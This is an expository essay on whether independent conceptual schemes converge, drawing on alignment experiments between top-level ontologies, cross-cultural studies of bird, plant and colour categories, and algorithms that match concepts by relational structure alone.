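In BFO and DOLCE, a vase is wholly present at every moment of its existence, while its firing in the kiln has earlier and later parts. DOLCE's term for things like the vase is "endurant", and its term for things like the firing is "perdurant". Designers of four-dimensional ontologies, such as HQDM, reject this division. For them, the vase has a Monday part and a Tuesday part, just as it has a neck and a base. They can also explain how the vase relates to its clay, because the vase is the part of the clay's history that runs from Monday to Friday.

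The Construction Innovation Hub's *A survey of Top-Level Ontologies* illustrates the choice with a glacier. From day to day it is a solid object that stays in place, but over geological time it flows like a river. Designers who separate objects from events commonly count two glaciers, an object and an event, while a four-dimensionalist counts one glacier viewed on two timescales.

Four-dimensional ontologies use a simple rule: two names refer to the same thing if what they name occupies exactly the same region of space and time. The President of the United States and the person in office fill the same space today, but they are different things because the President's extent goes back to George Washington. The drawback is that the rule doesn't explain how to recognise a president.

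GFO's designers chose different basic objects, called presentials, each of which exists at a single instant. A vase that lasts through time corresponds to a universal, called a persistant, whose instances are the presentials that are the vase at each instant.

### Reality or common sense

Designers also disagree about what their categories should describe. BFO's designers want categories for what exists according to science. Guarino wants DOLCE to make people's assumptions explicit, whether or not they are scientifically accurate, and judges a distinction mainly by whether it matches how people talk. For example, people say that a river's width is 100 metres "here", as if the river had one width that varies from place to place, although strictly each stretch has its own. Guarino takes this as a reason to look for a category of such local qualities.

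Someone building a descriptive ontology could therefore rely on a cook who classes a tomato as a vegetable, but a realist would consult only a botanist. Realists need not think their answer is final, however. *Between Heaven and Earth* (Beverley, 2025) lists realism among BFO's principles, along with fallibilism and perspectivalism, which allows for more than one view of the same reality.

This difference limits what we can learn from comparing BFO and DOLCE. If they disagree, one reason may be that scientific theories and ordinary speech divide things differently, so both teams could have succeeded at what they set out to do. A disagreement between two realist ontologies would be stronger evidence against convergence.

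### Matching three top levels

In 2013, Khan and Keet matched DOLCE, BFO and GFO by hand in *Addressing Issues in Foundational Ontology Mediation*. They ignored some of the philosophical differences, including the one about realism, because otherwise they would have found few or no correspondences.

Even so, they found only 17 correspondences between DOLCE and BFO, 23 between BFO and GFO, and 35 between GFO and DOLCE. About half of these 75 correspondences connect relations, such as "part of". Nine of the 17 between DOLCE and BFO connect classes. BFO had about 39 classes at the time, so fewer than a quarter had an equivalent in DOLCE.

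Khan and Keet then added the correspondences to the ontologies, starting with the most general, and used a reasoning program to look for contradictions. Of the 75 correspondences, 35 caused a contradiction. When they included smaller and more detailed versions of the ontologies, 42 of 85 correspondences failed this check. Fourteen categories and relations had a counterpart in all three ontologies, but only six could be treated as equivalent across all three.

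The class of temporal regions, or stretches of time, shows how a reasonable match can fail:

- DOLCE:Temporal_region ⊑ DOLCE:Abstract
- DOLCE:Abstract and DOLCE:Perdurant are disjoint.
- BFO:Temporal_region ⊑ BFO:Occurrent
- DOLCE:Perdurant ≡ BFO:Occurrent (a correspondence already accepted)

If the two classes of temporal region are also equivalent, last Tuesday is both abstract, as in DOLCE, and an occurrent, as in BFO. But every occurrent is a perdurant, and no perdurant is abstract, so the merged ontology implies that there are no stretches of time. In GFO, temporal regions are neither abstract nor occurrents, and Khan and Keet saw no way to reconcile the three. The designers would presumably all agree that last Tuesday is a stretch of time, but they disagree about which category stretches of time belong to.

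Some of the other conflicts can be resolved with a smaller change. GFO's class of roles includes roles in processes, which BFO's definition rules out, so the two classes can't be equivalent. Making BFO's class a subclass of GFO's removes the contradiction.

When the organisers of the anatomy contest repaired their reference alignment, they had to change only three of about 1,500 correspondences. Nearly half of Khan and Keet's correspondences failed, although people had chosen them all by hand. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because top-level ontologies contain many statements that one category excludes another, so a correspondence has more to contradict. The result also depends on the order of testing, in which Khan and Keet gave priority to the broadest categories. If they had given up the match between perdurants and occurrents, the match between BFO's and DOLCE's temporal regions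 might have survived.

People also disagreed about which categories correspond. GFO's own documentation lists 31 correspondences with DOLCE, but Khan and Keet could use only 13, in some cases because the ontologies had since changed. They accepted two of the seven correspondences in an earlier alignment of BFO and DOLCE. The earlier team had matched DOLCE's perdurants with BFO's processual entities, while Khan and Keet matched them with the broader class of occurrents. We would expect such disagreements if Quine were right that several translations can fit equally well, and that the choice is freest for the most general terms. But the designers could still clarify the definitions in dispute, so this case doesn't show that no fact could settle the matter.

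Khan and Keet tried seven matching programs, and the best found only 31% of the 75 correspondences. LogMap was the most accurate, with 16 of its 17 proposals correct, but it found just 21%. Some programs matched DOLCE's "quality-space" (for example, the range of possible colours) with GFO's "Space" because of the shared word. They also missed the match between "perdurant" and "Occurrent". The names at this level are technical terms from philosophy, and the programs had no dictionary for them.

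### Changing the top level of a domain ontology

If top-level ontologies were interchangeable, anyone could move a domain ontology from one to another. Khan and Keet tested this in *Feasibility of Automated Foundational Ontology Interchangeability* (2014) with the program SUGOI, which used only correspondences that had caused no contradictions.

One test case was a data mining ontology that used DOLCE. Its class DataType is a subclass of DOLCE's Abstract, which is equivalent to GFO's Abstract. SUGOI could therefore make DataType a subclass of GFO's Abstract, which counts as a successful swap.

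The class Strategy is a subclass of DOLCE's non-physical endurant, which has no equivalent in GFO. SUGOI therefore kept non-physical endurant in the new ontology and searched up the hierarchy until it found a class with an equivalent, DOLCE's Endurant, which matches GFO's Presential. Strategy remained a kind of non-physical endurant, which became a kind of presential. Such a swap counts as failed because the domain class still depends on part of the old top level. Strategy is still in the new ontology, but a program that uses only GFO's categories can classify it only as a presential.

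The success rate is the number of successful links divided by the number of all links between the domain classes and either top level. The table shows the results for 14 domain ontologies. Khan and Keet moved each one to both of the other top levels.

| Original top level | Domain ontologies | Lowest and highest success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFO | 6 | 33% to 82% | 63% |
| DOLCE | 5 | 5% to 50% | 30% |
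| GFO | 3 | 2% to 20% | 16% |

Khan and Keet report an overall average of 36%, which is the average of the three rows. The average over all 28 swaps is about 41%, because more of the ontologies started from BFO.

Khan and Keet suggest that BFO scored high because the version they used was a bare hierarchy with no relations of its own, so designers who used it had committed themselves to less. Its score doesn't show that its categories are the most natural. DOLCE does have its own relations, including one that links an apple to its colour and another that links the colour to its value, red. After conversion, the ontologies still contained 308 references to the first relation and 180 to the second. GFO has a similar relation for values, but treating it as equivalent to DOLCE's would have caused a contradiction.

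None of these swaps changed the conclusions a reasoning program could draw about the domain classes. This was partly to be expected, since SUGOI copied every statement about the domain unchanged, but it suggests that the designers relied little on the top level when they described data mining or infectious diseases.

### From one standard to several

Around 2000, a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, set out to write a single standard upper ontology. The group had several candidates, including SUMO, but never issued a standard.

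Twenty years later, researchers in Cambridge needed a top level for a shared model of data about Britain's buildings and infrastructure. Their survey for the Construction Innovation Hub covers 37 candidates. Only a few of the designers stated their basic choices explicitly, and those who did tended either to make most of the possible distinctions or to reject them. BFO makes five such distinctions, according to the survey, and so has six basic kinds of thing, while IDEAS, an ontology for defence data, has one.

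The candidates did agree on some points. Wherever the designers took a position on time, they treated past and future things as no less real than present ones. Philosophers still argue about this, but the Construction Innovation Hub gives a practical explanation for the designers' choice. If only present things existed, a database would have to keep reclassifying its contents as the future became the present and then the past. The agreement seems to come from a shared task, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts, so it is weak evidence about the nature of time.

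The international standard, ISO/IEC 21838, leaves the choice between the candidates open. Its first part, from 2019, requires designers to document how their ontology deals with 15 topics, including change, parts and wholes, causality and fiction. One question is whether two material objects can occupy exactly the same place at the same time, the question raised by the vase and its clay. An ontology can meet the standard with either answer. Each later part describes an ontology that meets the requirements: BFO in part 2, DOLCE in part 3 and TUpper, which draws on ontologies from existing standards, in part 4. A fifth part, on the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), has been approved for registration as a draft standard, according to *gUFO* (Almeida, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2026).

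The standard acknowledges that the candidates' choices are sometimes incompatible. So experts have agreed on which topics a top-level ontology should cover, but not on what it should contain.

### One shared top level or several

Ontological pluralists accept this outcome. They hold that more than one set of general categories can describe the world adequately, and that the best one depends on the task. OntoCommons (2024), a European project on industrial data, takes this approach. Its top layer consists of BFO, DOLCE, a materials-science ontology called EMMO, and alignments between them. EMMO's designers forbid objects outside space and time, while DOLCE has a category for them, so nobody could simply merge the two. The project also uses "bridge concepts", separate reference points that let people link classes from several ontologies.

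Supporters of a single top level reply that it saves work. Connecting ten domain ontologies directly takes 45 alignments, one for each pair, whereas attaching each to a shared top level takes ten sets of links. Each additional top level must be aligned with the others, and half of those correspondences may fail. For example, the mapping in *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* lets people combine records of where data came from with the many ontologies already attached to BFO. According to *gistBFO*, which connects a business ontology to BFO for similar reasons, the US Department of Defense and intelligence community have adopted BFO as a baseline standard.

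This arithmetic overstates the benefit of a single top level, though. Two ontologies may both class the heart and the liver as material objects, but someone still has to match heart with heart and liver with liver. Engineers who used the same top-level ontology for the same topic could also produce models that contradicted each other, which is partly why the organisers started the seven-ontology comparison.

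Guarino's position lies between the two. He hopes that BFO and DOLCE can share a common core, which each side would extend in its own way. There has been some movement towards this. BFO's designers once seemed to hold that when a red rose turns brown, one particular colour replaces another. They now treat the rose's colour as a single thing that changes, much as DOLCE's designers always have. The two groups had been talking for two decades, so persuasion may explain the change just as well as independent discovery does.

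### When the top level affects the classes below

Many disagreements about the most general categories make no difference to more specific questions. The seven teams also modelled a flower that is red in summer and brown in autumn. In BFO and GFO, "red" names a universal, in DOLCE a region in a space of colours, and in UFO a class. TUpper's designers don't treat colours as things at all. Yet all the teams would say that the flower was red in July.

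Conflicts such as the one over temporal regions can also be harmless. If two calendars, one attached to BFO and the other to DOLCE, both had a class Tuesday, people could match the two classes and exchange appointments. The contradiction appears only if someone also connects the two top levels. UMLS avoids conflicts between medical hierarchies in the same way.

In a third case from the comparison, Mr Potter, the teacher of class 2C, resigns at the start of the spring break, and Mrs Bumblebee takes over when the break ends. In BFO, a role such as being the teacher of 2C exists only while somebody has it. In DOLCE, the role is a concept that continues to exist when nobody has it. A school could find its vacancies in a DOLCE-based system by looking for unfilled roles, but in a BFO-based one it would have to record a vacancy as something else. BFO's roles and DOLCE's would match on every day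 of term, so anyone who checked them only then would have no reason to doubt that they correspond.

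## Do human groups without contact form the same categories?

Most designers of the ontologies compared so far wrote in English and had similar schooling, which may explain much of their agreement. A hunter in the mountains of New Guinea and a German ornithologist have far less in common. A shared textbook can't explain their agreement, though having the same kind of eyes and brain might.

### Names for birds and plants

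In the 1920s the biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in New Guinea's Arfak Mountains with the help of local hunters. He recorded the Latin name and the hunters' name for each bird, which gave 137 species and 136 local names. The only two species that shared a name were small green warblers. Mayr told the Academy of Achievement that the right old man would surely have had a name for the 137th species too. Jared Diamond later did similar work with the Fore, another New Guinea people. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* reports that 85% of the Fore's 110 bird categories matched a scientific category perfectly.

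Plant categories match botanical species less well. The anthropologist Brent Berlin and two botanists compared 471 plant categories of the Tzeltal Maya, farmers in the Mexican highlands, with botanical species. These were everyday categories at about the level of "oak" or "pine". LON-CAPA's *Lecture 12. Ethnobiological classification* gives the results.

| What the Tzeltal category covers | Categories | Share |
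|---|---|---|
| One species | 291 | 61% |
| Several species of one genus | 98 | 21% |
| Species from more than one genus | 65 | 14% |
| Part of one species | 17 | 4% |

The category *ch'ilwet*, for example, covers about five species of the shrub *Lantana*, and *tah* covers several pines and at least one fir. Most mismatches are differences in how finely the plants are divided, which is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Only the 65 categories that mix genera could conflict with the botanists' groups, and some of those may just be broader.

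The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count matches. In 1966, Berlin's own team found that only 34% of Tzeltal plant names corresponded to a species and attributed most of those matches to Spanish influence, according to Ludwig's *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*. Estimates for Tzeltal animals range from 44% to 92%, depending on the method. According to a description of two Tzeltal glossaries by Ancient Americas, one-to-one matches are rare.

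*Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) uses one measure to compare bird categories in three unrelated languages with scientific groups. A category matches if it contains all the local species in some scientific group (a species, genus, family or order) and no others. Against a 2023 checklist, 55 of 77 categories (71%) matched in Anindilyakwa, from an island off northern Australia; 74 of 86 (86%) in Tlingit, from Alaska; and 52 of 68 (76%) in Zapotec, from Mexico.

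This measure overstates agreement, because a name for a single species automatically counts as a match. Local birds are also easier to sort than the world's birds, because people naming the birds of one forest rarely have to compare populations on distant islands.

Some of the mismatches are more than differences in how finely the categories are divided. The Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija* covers the little eagle, the black falcon and two kites, but not the brown falcon, so it overlaps with the scientific group of falcons without either containing the other.

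### Usefulness and the broadest groups

Some categories group species by whether and how people use them. The Tzeltal category *bol lu'* covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown. *'Some Gave It to Cow, Others to Woman'* (2026) reports that Hungarian villagers in Romania use one name, *bergőburján*, for several orchids with similar tubers and a supposed stimulating effect.

Usefulness doesn't explain every category, however. *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (Hunn 1975) reports that the Tzeltal distinguish 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only eight kinds of butterflies and moths, and attributes this partly to cultural importance. But the Tzeltal also have 158 categories of birds, most of which have no known cultural significance.

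Even within one community, people don't all have the same categories. *Traditional ecological knowledge and local language amid a gold rush* (2026) reports that among the Awiakay of New Guinea, far more men than women could name the azure kingfisher. Hunn dealt with this variation by describing what an imaginary "omniscient informant" would know. This informant recognises five kinds of robin, although no real informant named all five. Hunn argues that any Tzeltal speaker with enough experience of the five birds would tell them apart. That is plausible, but it assumes some of the agreement the comparison is meant to test.

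Agreement is weakest for the broadest groups, as it was for top-level ontologies. Anindilyakwa has no word for "bird", and the nearest term, *wurrajija*, also covers bats and most kinds of insects. The Tzeltal divide larger fungi into fleshy ones that grow on the ground and ones that grow on wood, which is not how biologists divide them. By contrast, *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) reports that the Itza' Maya of Guatemala and people raised in Michigan both favour the level of oak and robin when they generalise about living things.

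The Itza' also classify bats with birds. Ludwig points out that, besides flight, bats and birds share light bones, a fast metabolism, many of the same enemies and a diet of fruit and insects, and that both spread seeds. The category therefore doesn't rest on one superficial property, as a biologist might object. These similarities may matter more than ancestry to people who live in a forest. On this view, nature has several sets of boundaries, and people choose among them according to their interests. Jaguars differ from other animals by every relevant criterion, so separate peoples and modern biologists all have a category for them.

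Wentworth also thinks that interests affect which concepts people pick, not which ones exist. This leaves open how many sets of boundaries there are. If there are very many, two groups could both describe nature correctly and still share few concepts.

### The same birds or the same eyes?

Berlin used to ask a student to sort a basket of Amazonian bird skins. The student's piles matched the groups recognised by ornithologists and by the Huambisa and Aguaruna, the Peruvian peoples who had supplied the birds. Berlin concluded that they were all seeing the same natural boundaries.

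The anthropologist Scott Atran offered another explanation, that all human groups have the same perceptual system. Many cultures have a category of trees, for example, although trees are not a group in scientific classification. If he is right, shared perception is a common cause of the similar categories, much as a shared textbook would be.

Wilson and Kemp tested this by comparing two editions of a bird checklist. The 1974 edition relied mainly on what people could observe, whereas DNA evidence influenced the 2023 edition. For every pair of birds in each language, they used the distance between the two in a classification to predict whether the birds shared a name. The 1974 edition gave better predictions than the 2023 one in all three languages, and both did better than an evolutionary tree.

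Adding physical measurements, such as weight and beak length, improved the predictions again. The little eagle and the whistling kite belong to different families in the 1974 list, but they have similar builds. Including the measurements raised the estimated probability that they share a name from 39% to 66%, and in Anindilyakwa they do share one.

So some of the agreement between local names and science comes from human eyesight, but most of it remains after the change of checklist. The number of exact matches stayed the same in Anindilyakwa, fell by two in Tlingit and rose by one in Zapotec. Birds that look alike are usually related, so eyesight is a fairly good guide to ancestry. Sometimes it was a better guide than the science of the time. The Iban of Borneo had long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, and botanists accepted the distinction only after a recent genetic study.

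Contact with Europeans is another possible common cause, since Spanish speakers reached Mexico centuries before anthropologists did. In one Zapotec community, 18% of the elements in everyday plant names are Spanish loans after 470 years of contact, as Hunn reports in *Mixtepec Zapotec Ethnobiological Classification*. Borrowing on this scale leaves most of the vocabulary local. Berlin was also struck by how closely the plant categories of the Hanunóo in the Philippines resembled those of the Tzeltal, and joked that the two peoples must have been in touch across the Pacific. (The Hanunóo divide more finely than botanists, with over 1,800 categories for fewer than 1,300 species.)

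Researchers may also read their own concepts into a translation. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) describes how scientists and Yolŋu people in northern Australia struggled to agree on a translation of "species". The Yolŋu word *mala* can refer to a group such as reptiles, but it has no fixed rank in a hierarchy. One Yolŋu collaborator understood "species" to mean all of life. Mayr and Hunn reduced this problem by asking people to name actual animals. Their method can show which animals a name covers but, as with Quine's rabbit, not what kind of thing the speaker means by it.

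### Colour words

Colours shade into one another without gaps, so they are a harder test of convergence than birds. Researchers on the World Color Survey showed 330 coloured chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrial societies. They interviewed an average of 24 people per language, according to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*. Paul Kay and Terry Regier later found that colour categories in different languages centre on similar colours far more often than they would by chance. But languages differ in how many colour terms they have, and many have one word for both green and blue.

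In 2007 Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that languages divide colours so that similar ones fall together and dissimilar ones fall apart. They scored each possible division by adding up two quantities:

- the similarity of every pair of colours in the same category
- the dissimilarity (1 minus the similarity) of every pair in different categories.

Take two reds with a similarity of 0.9 and a green with a similarity of 0.1 to each. Putting the reds together and the green apart scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. Grouping one red with the green scores only 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1. (These similarities are invented.)

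The range of colours that people can perceive is uneven. Yellow, for example, is most vivid when light, and blue when darker. Some ways of dividing the range into categories therefore score better than others, even though it has no gaps. The best-scoring divisions into three, four, five and six categories resembled the systems of some real languages. The method works less well for larger vocabularies. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, got mixed results for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory ones for eleven, the usual number in industrialised societies.

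Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, allow for the fact that a larger vocabulary has a cost. A speaker has a colour in mind (M) and chooses a word (W), from which a listener tries to work out the actual colour (U). An efficient language minimises

I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, or how much information the words carry about what the speaker has in mind. The second is its accuracy, or how much the words reveal about the colour. Suppose there are eight equally common shades. With one word for all of them, complexity is 0 bits and the listener learns nothing. Two words covering four shades each give a complexity of 1 bit, and eight separate words give 3 bits. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy, so more distinctions are worth making when β is higher.

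Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies are close to the best possible trade-off, and that they resemble the computed systems when only β varies between languages. The theory therefore predicts a limited family of good systems rather than a single one. Languages with a similar β should have similar categories, and languages with different values of β should differ mainly in granularity. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the theory to names for animals and manufactured objects, with some success.

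The survey's choice of colours may have made languages look more alike than they are. Apart from the greys, its chips were all as vivid as possible, and interviewers asked for a basic colour word for each one. Jraissati and Douven (2018) point out in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* that little is known about how people categorise duller colours, which include most colours of soil, stone and dry grass.

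The evidence for shared categories is less clear when people are free not to answer. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the Hadza of Tanzania named only about half of 23 coloured tiles on average, and that a typical tile received eight different names from different people. Yet in 74% of cases, all the tiles to which one person gave the same name fell within a single colour category common in the world's languages. This is only moderate evidence for common categories, because a name that someone gives to one or two tiles will easily fit inside a broad category.

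This efficiency may not depend on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had artificial networks play a colour-discrimination game. The networks reached a balance of accuracy and complexity similar to that of human languages because they had to communicate in separate words. But similar efficiency doesn't guarantee similar categories. In a later experiment of this kind, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025), the networks received each colour as coordinates in a system designed to match human colour vision. A learner with different colour vision could be just as efficient but draw the boundaries between colours elsewhere.

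### Word meanings in 41 languages

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. For each language, they used a program that had learned word embeddings from a large body of text, placing words that occur in similar contexts close together. They took a word, found its nearest neighbours and looked up the translations of all these words in a second language. They then tested whether the neighbours closest to the word in the first language were also closest to its translation in the second.

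Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships aligned best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and manufactured objects aligned much less well. The poor result for natural kinds need not contradict the findings on birds, because Mayr recorded which birds share a name, while Thompson and colleagues measured what people write about things. Two peoples can apply their words for "rabbit" to exactly the same animals even if one writes mostly about pets and the other about stew. Similarly, words for "rose" suggest romance in some languages but not in others. In the terms used for conference ontologies, these languages group things the same way but relate concepts to one another differently.

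Numbers may align well partly because they form a tight system of their own. The neighbours of "seven" are "six" and "eight" in any language that counts this way.

This method depends on a list of meanings that someone has already matched across languages, so it can't show how often a word has no equivalent. *Beyond English* gives the Russian *toska* and the Portuguese *saudade* as examples of words that are hard to translate. It also notes that even familiar translations can differ in meaning. The word for "anger" is closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and to pride in Austronesian languages. Researchers can also look for pairs of meanings that share a word, as "arm" and "hand" share *ruka* in Russian. *From Text to Thought* explains that this often happens when speakers see two things as similar. This second method still needs a list of meanings, but not a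 large body of text in every language.

Thompson and colleagues also found that word meanings were more alike in languages that were closer geographically, historically or culturally, so contact and common ancestry explain some of the agreement. But some of the resemblance between neighbours may come from their surroundings, because neighbouring peoples often share a landscape and weather, and *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026) links similarities in meaning to climate.

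### Inventing categories in the laboratory

Because the history of a language can't be rerun, researchers can instead start many small communities from scratch. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) recruited 1,480 people online and assigned them to 80 pairs and 15 groups each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people. All the participants categorised the same 1,500 unfamiliar shapes, which changed gradually from one to the next with no natural boundaries.

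In each round, the program paired the members of a group at random. One person in each pair saw three shapes with one highlighted, and typed a label of up to six characters. The other saw the same three shapes in a different order and had to use the label to pick the right one. Both earned ten cents if the choice was correct. Players never saw the same shape twice, so they could reuse a label only by treating different shapes as one kind. Everyone played at least 100 rounds, and together they invented nearly 5,000 labels.

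Separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels, while separate groups of 50 shared 50% and also divided the shapes in similar places. (Two groups with three labels each would score 50% if they shared two, because they would have four distinct labels between them.) Extra rounds only entrenched each pair's own system and didn't make the pairs' systems more alike.

Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by a tipping point. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most occurred to hardly anyone. In the model, a label tends to spread once about a quarter of a group has introduced it. In a pair, any label that one person thinks of already has half the group behind it, so a rare label can easily win. In a group of 50, it needs 13 people. If each person has a 40% chance of thinking of "crab", at least 13 will do so about 99% of the time. A label with a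 2% chance will almost never get that far. (These two rates are invented.)

The researchers also tested whether people had settled on "crab" because it described the shapes best. They ran six more groups of 24 in which 37% of the members secretly worked for them and used the rare label "sumo" for the same shapes. "Sumo" beat "crab" in all six. These groups also had 58% of their labels in common with one another, compared with 35% for independent groups of 24. The planted members were a common cause of this extra agreement.

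The main objection is that all 1,480 people lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. They had never met, but they had grown up with the same animals, cartoons and words, which could be why "crab" was so popular. The experiment does show how a large group can turn its members' weak shared preferences into a stable system, which helps explain how societies whose members disagree could still arrive at similar categories. But this explanation works only if the societies start with similar preferences. If "crab" came most easily to people in one country and some other label to people in another, larger groups in the two countries would settle more reliably on different labels.

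## Can concepts be matched by structure alone, without shared words?

People who compare two schemes usually start from something outside both of them. Matching programs compare labels, Mayr asked hunters to name actual birds, and Thompson and colleagues relied on lists of translations. But if someone replaced every name with a meaningless code and kept only the relations between the concepts, it might still be possible to work out which concepts match.

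Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, and Edward Feigenbaum thought concepts could be matched by structure alone. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, quote their claim that people could rename everything in an enormous knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, and still reconstruct the original names. A match found this way would be better evidence of convergence than matching labels, since two builders can use the same word for different concepts.

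### Four concepts without names

Suppose Anna rates how different four animals are from one another, from 0 (identical) to 10. Ben rates the same four animals, but someone has replaced their names in his table with codes. (All the ratings are invented.)

| Anna | cat | dog | shark | tortoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| shark | 9 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| tortoise | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

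| Ben | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Q | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| S | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

There are 24 ways to pair the animals with the codes, and only one makes the tables agree. Anna's smallest difference is between cat and dog, and Ben's is between Q and S. Her largest is between cat and shark, and his is between R and S. Cat appears in both of Anna's pairs and S in both of Ben's, so S is the cat. Q is therefore the dog and R the shark, which leaves P as the tortoise.

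Now suppose Anna and Ben both think that cats and dogs are equally unlike sharks (8) and equally unlike tortoises (6). Swapping cat and dog then leaves Anna's table unchanged, so Ben's table can't show whether S is the cat or the dog. More careful ratings of the same four animals wouldn't remove this symmetry. Adding a fifth animal might, if both Anna and Ben thought that wolves were more like dogs than like cats.

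The conference ontologies contain symmetries too. In the ekaw fragment, Accepted_Paper and Rejected_Paper have the same place in the hierarchy, so only their names distinguish them. The same is true of Acceptance and Rejection in the cmt fragment.

Quine's problem is harder to remove. If Ben's concepts referred to brief stages in animals' lives rather than whole animals, his table could still be identical to Anna's, and adding wolves wouldn't reveal the difference.

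### ABSURDIST

Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program called ABSURDIST, partly in reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor had argued that if a concept's meaning depended on the concepts around it, people with different beliefs might share no concepts. For example, John may think that mushrooms grow from seeds, while Joan knows that they grow from spores. Goldstone and Rogosky answered that John's and Joan's concepts only have to correspond, meaning that they have equivalent roles in their conceptual systems, even if they aren't identical.

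ABSURDIST gives each possible pairing of a concept q in one system with a concept x in the other a strength C between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. It then calculates how well that pairing fits with all the others. For two systems of n concepts each,

support(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × C(r, y) / (n − 1)

D is the distance between two concepts in the same system, and the sum covers every other concept r in the first system and y in the second. In the first pair of tables, pairing dog with Q fully supports pairing cat with S, because cat and dog are 2 apart, S and Q are also 2 apart, and e⁰ = 1. It hardly supports pairing cat with P, because P and Q are 6 apart and e⁻⁴ is about 0.02. A pairing loses strength if rival pairings for the same concepts are strong. After many rounds, most strengths are close to 0 or 1.

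To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane, made a copy with each point slightly displaced, and gave ABSURDIST only the distances between points within each set. With 0.3% noise, it matched every point correctly in less than half of the trials with three points, but in 74% with five points and 92% with 15. With twice the noise, it succeeded in 23% of trials with three points, not much better than the one-in-six chance of guessing correctly. With 15 points it succeeded in 17%, while a random guess would be right about once in 1.3 trillion tries.

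Giving the program one correct pair at the start greatly improved its matching. In noisy systems of 15 points, it matched 31% of the points correctly without a hint. If the hint had affected only that pair, accuracy would have risen to at most 35.6%, but the actual gain was far larger. The program could also distinguish two points whose distances to the other points were the same four numbers in a different order, because it used the relations among those other points.

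In these tests, the second system was always a copy of the first, so they show that a program can recover a common structure from distances alone, but not that separately built schemes have one. The program's single measure of distance is also much simpler than the relations in an ontology. *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extended the program to several types of relation at once.

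### Concepts from text and from photographs

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) looked for common structure in real data. They took embeddings that an algorithm had learned from text, based on which words occur together, and applied the same algorithm to about nine million photographs, based on which things appear together in a picture.

For any mapping between the two systems, they listed the similarity of every pair of concepts in each system and calculated how well the two lists agreed in rank. They then compared this agreement with the mapping's accuracy, using up to 10,000 random mappings at each level of accuracy. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

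But the correct mapping doesn't always have the highest agreement. Roads and Love measured this on a scale from 0, where every wrong mapping has higher agreement than the correct one, to 1, where none does. Sets of 10 concepts averaged 0.50 with two systems, based on text and images, and 0.61 with a third based on sound recordings. Sets of 59 concepts averaged 0.945 with two systems and 0.954 with three. Even then, a huge number of wrong mappings could score higher than the correct one, because 59 concepts allow about 10⁸⁰ mappings.

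The wrong mappings that score well probably contain mostly small mistakes. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, lowered the agreement by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds, such as pear and violin.

Roads and Love knew the correct mapping in advance and didn't try to find it. Their image system also depended on language, because people and programs had already labelled the things in each photograph. The researchers got a relatively high score with another system, which a neural network had learned from pixels without labels. But even in that system, each concept was represented by a picture from a category that people had named.

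Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that Schnaus and colleagues later searched for the mapping between a vision model's categories and a language model's. With ten categories, Schnaus and colleagues could check all 3.6 million possible mappings, and in the best case they matched every category correctly. They also built an image classifier without any paired examples of images and text. It was right 51.1% of the time on a standard ten-category test, where guessing would give 10%.

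### Gromov–Wasserstein matching

Nobody can check every mapping between larger systems. Gromov–Wasserstein matching searches instead for the one that distorts distances least, and it allows partial matches along the way. It looks for the table of weights Γ that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

D_ij is the distance between items i and j in the first system, D′_kl is the distance between k and l in the second, and Γ_ik is how strongly i is matched with k. The sum covers all combinations of i, j, k and l. A mapping scores worse if it matches two items that are close together with two that are far apart.

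The correct mapping between Anna's first table and Ben's has a mismatch score of 0. Swapping cat and dog changes four of the six distances by 1 each, which gives a score of 4 (counting each pair of animals once, with full weights). Swapping cat and shark gives a score of 80. In larger systems, a program can get stuck on a mapping that no small change improves, so researchers run it many times and keep the mapping with the lowest score.

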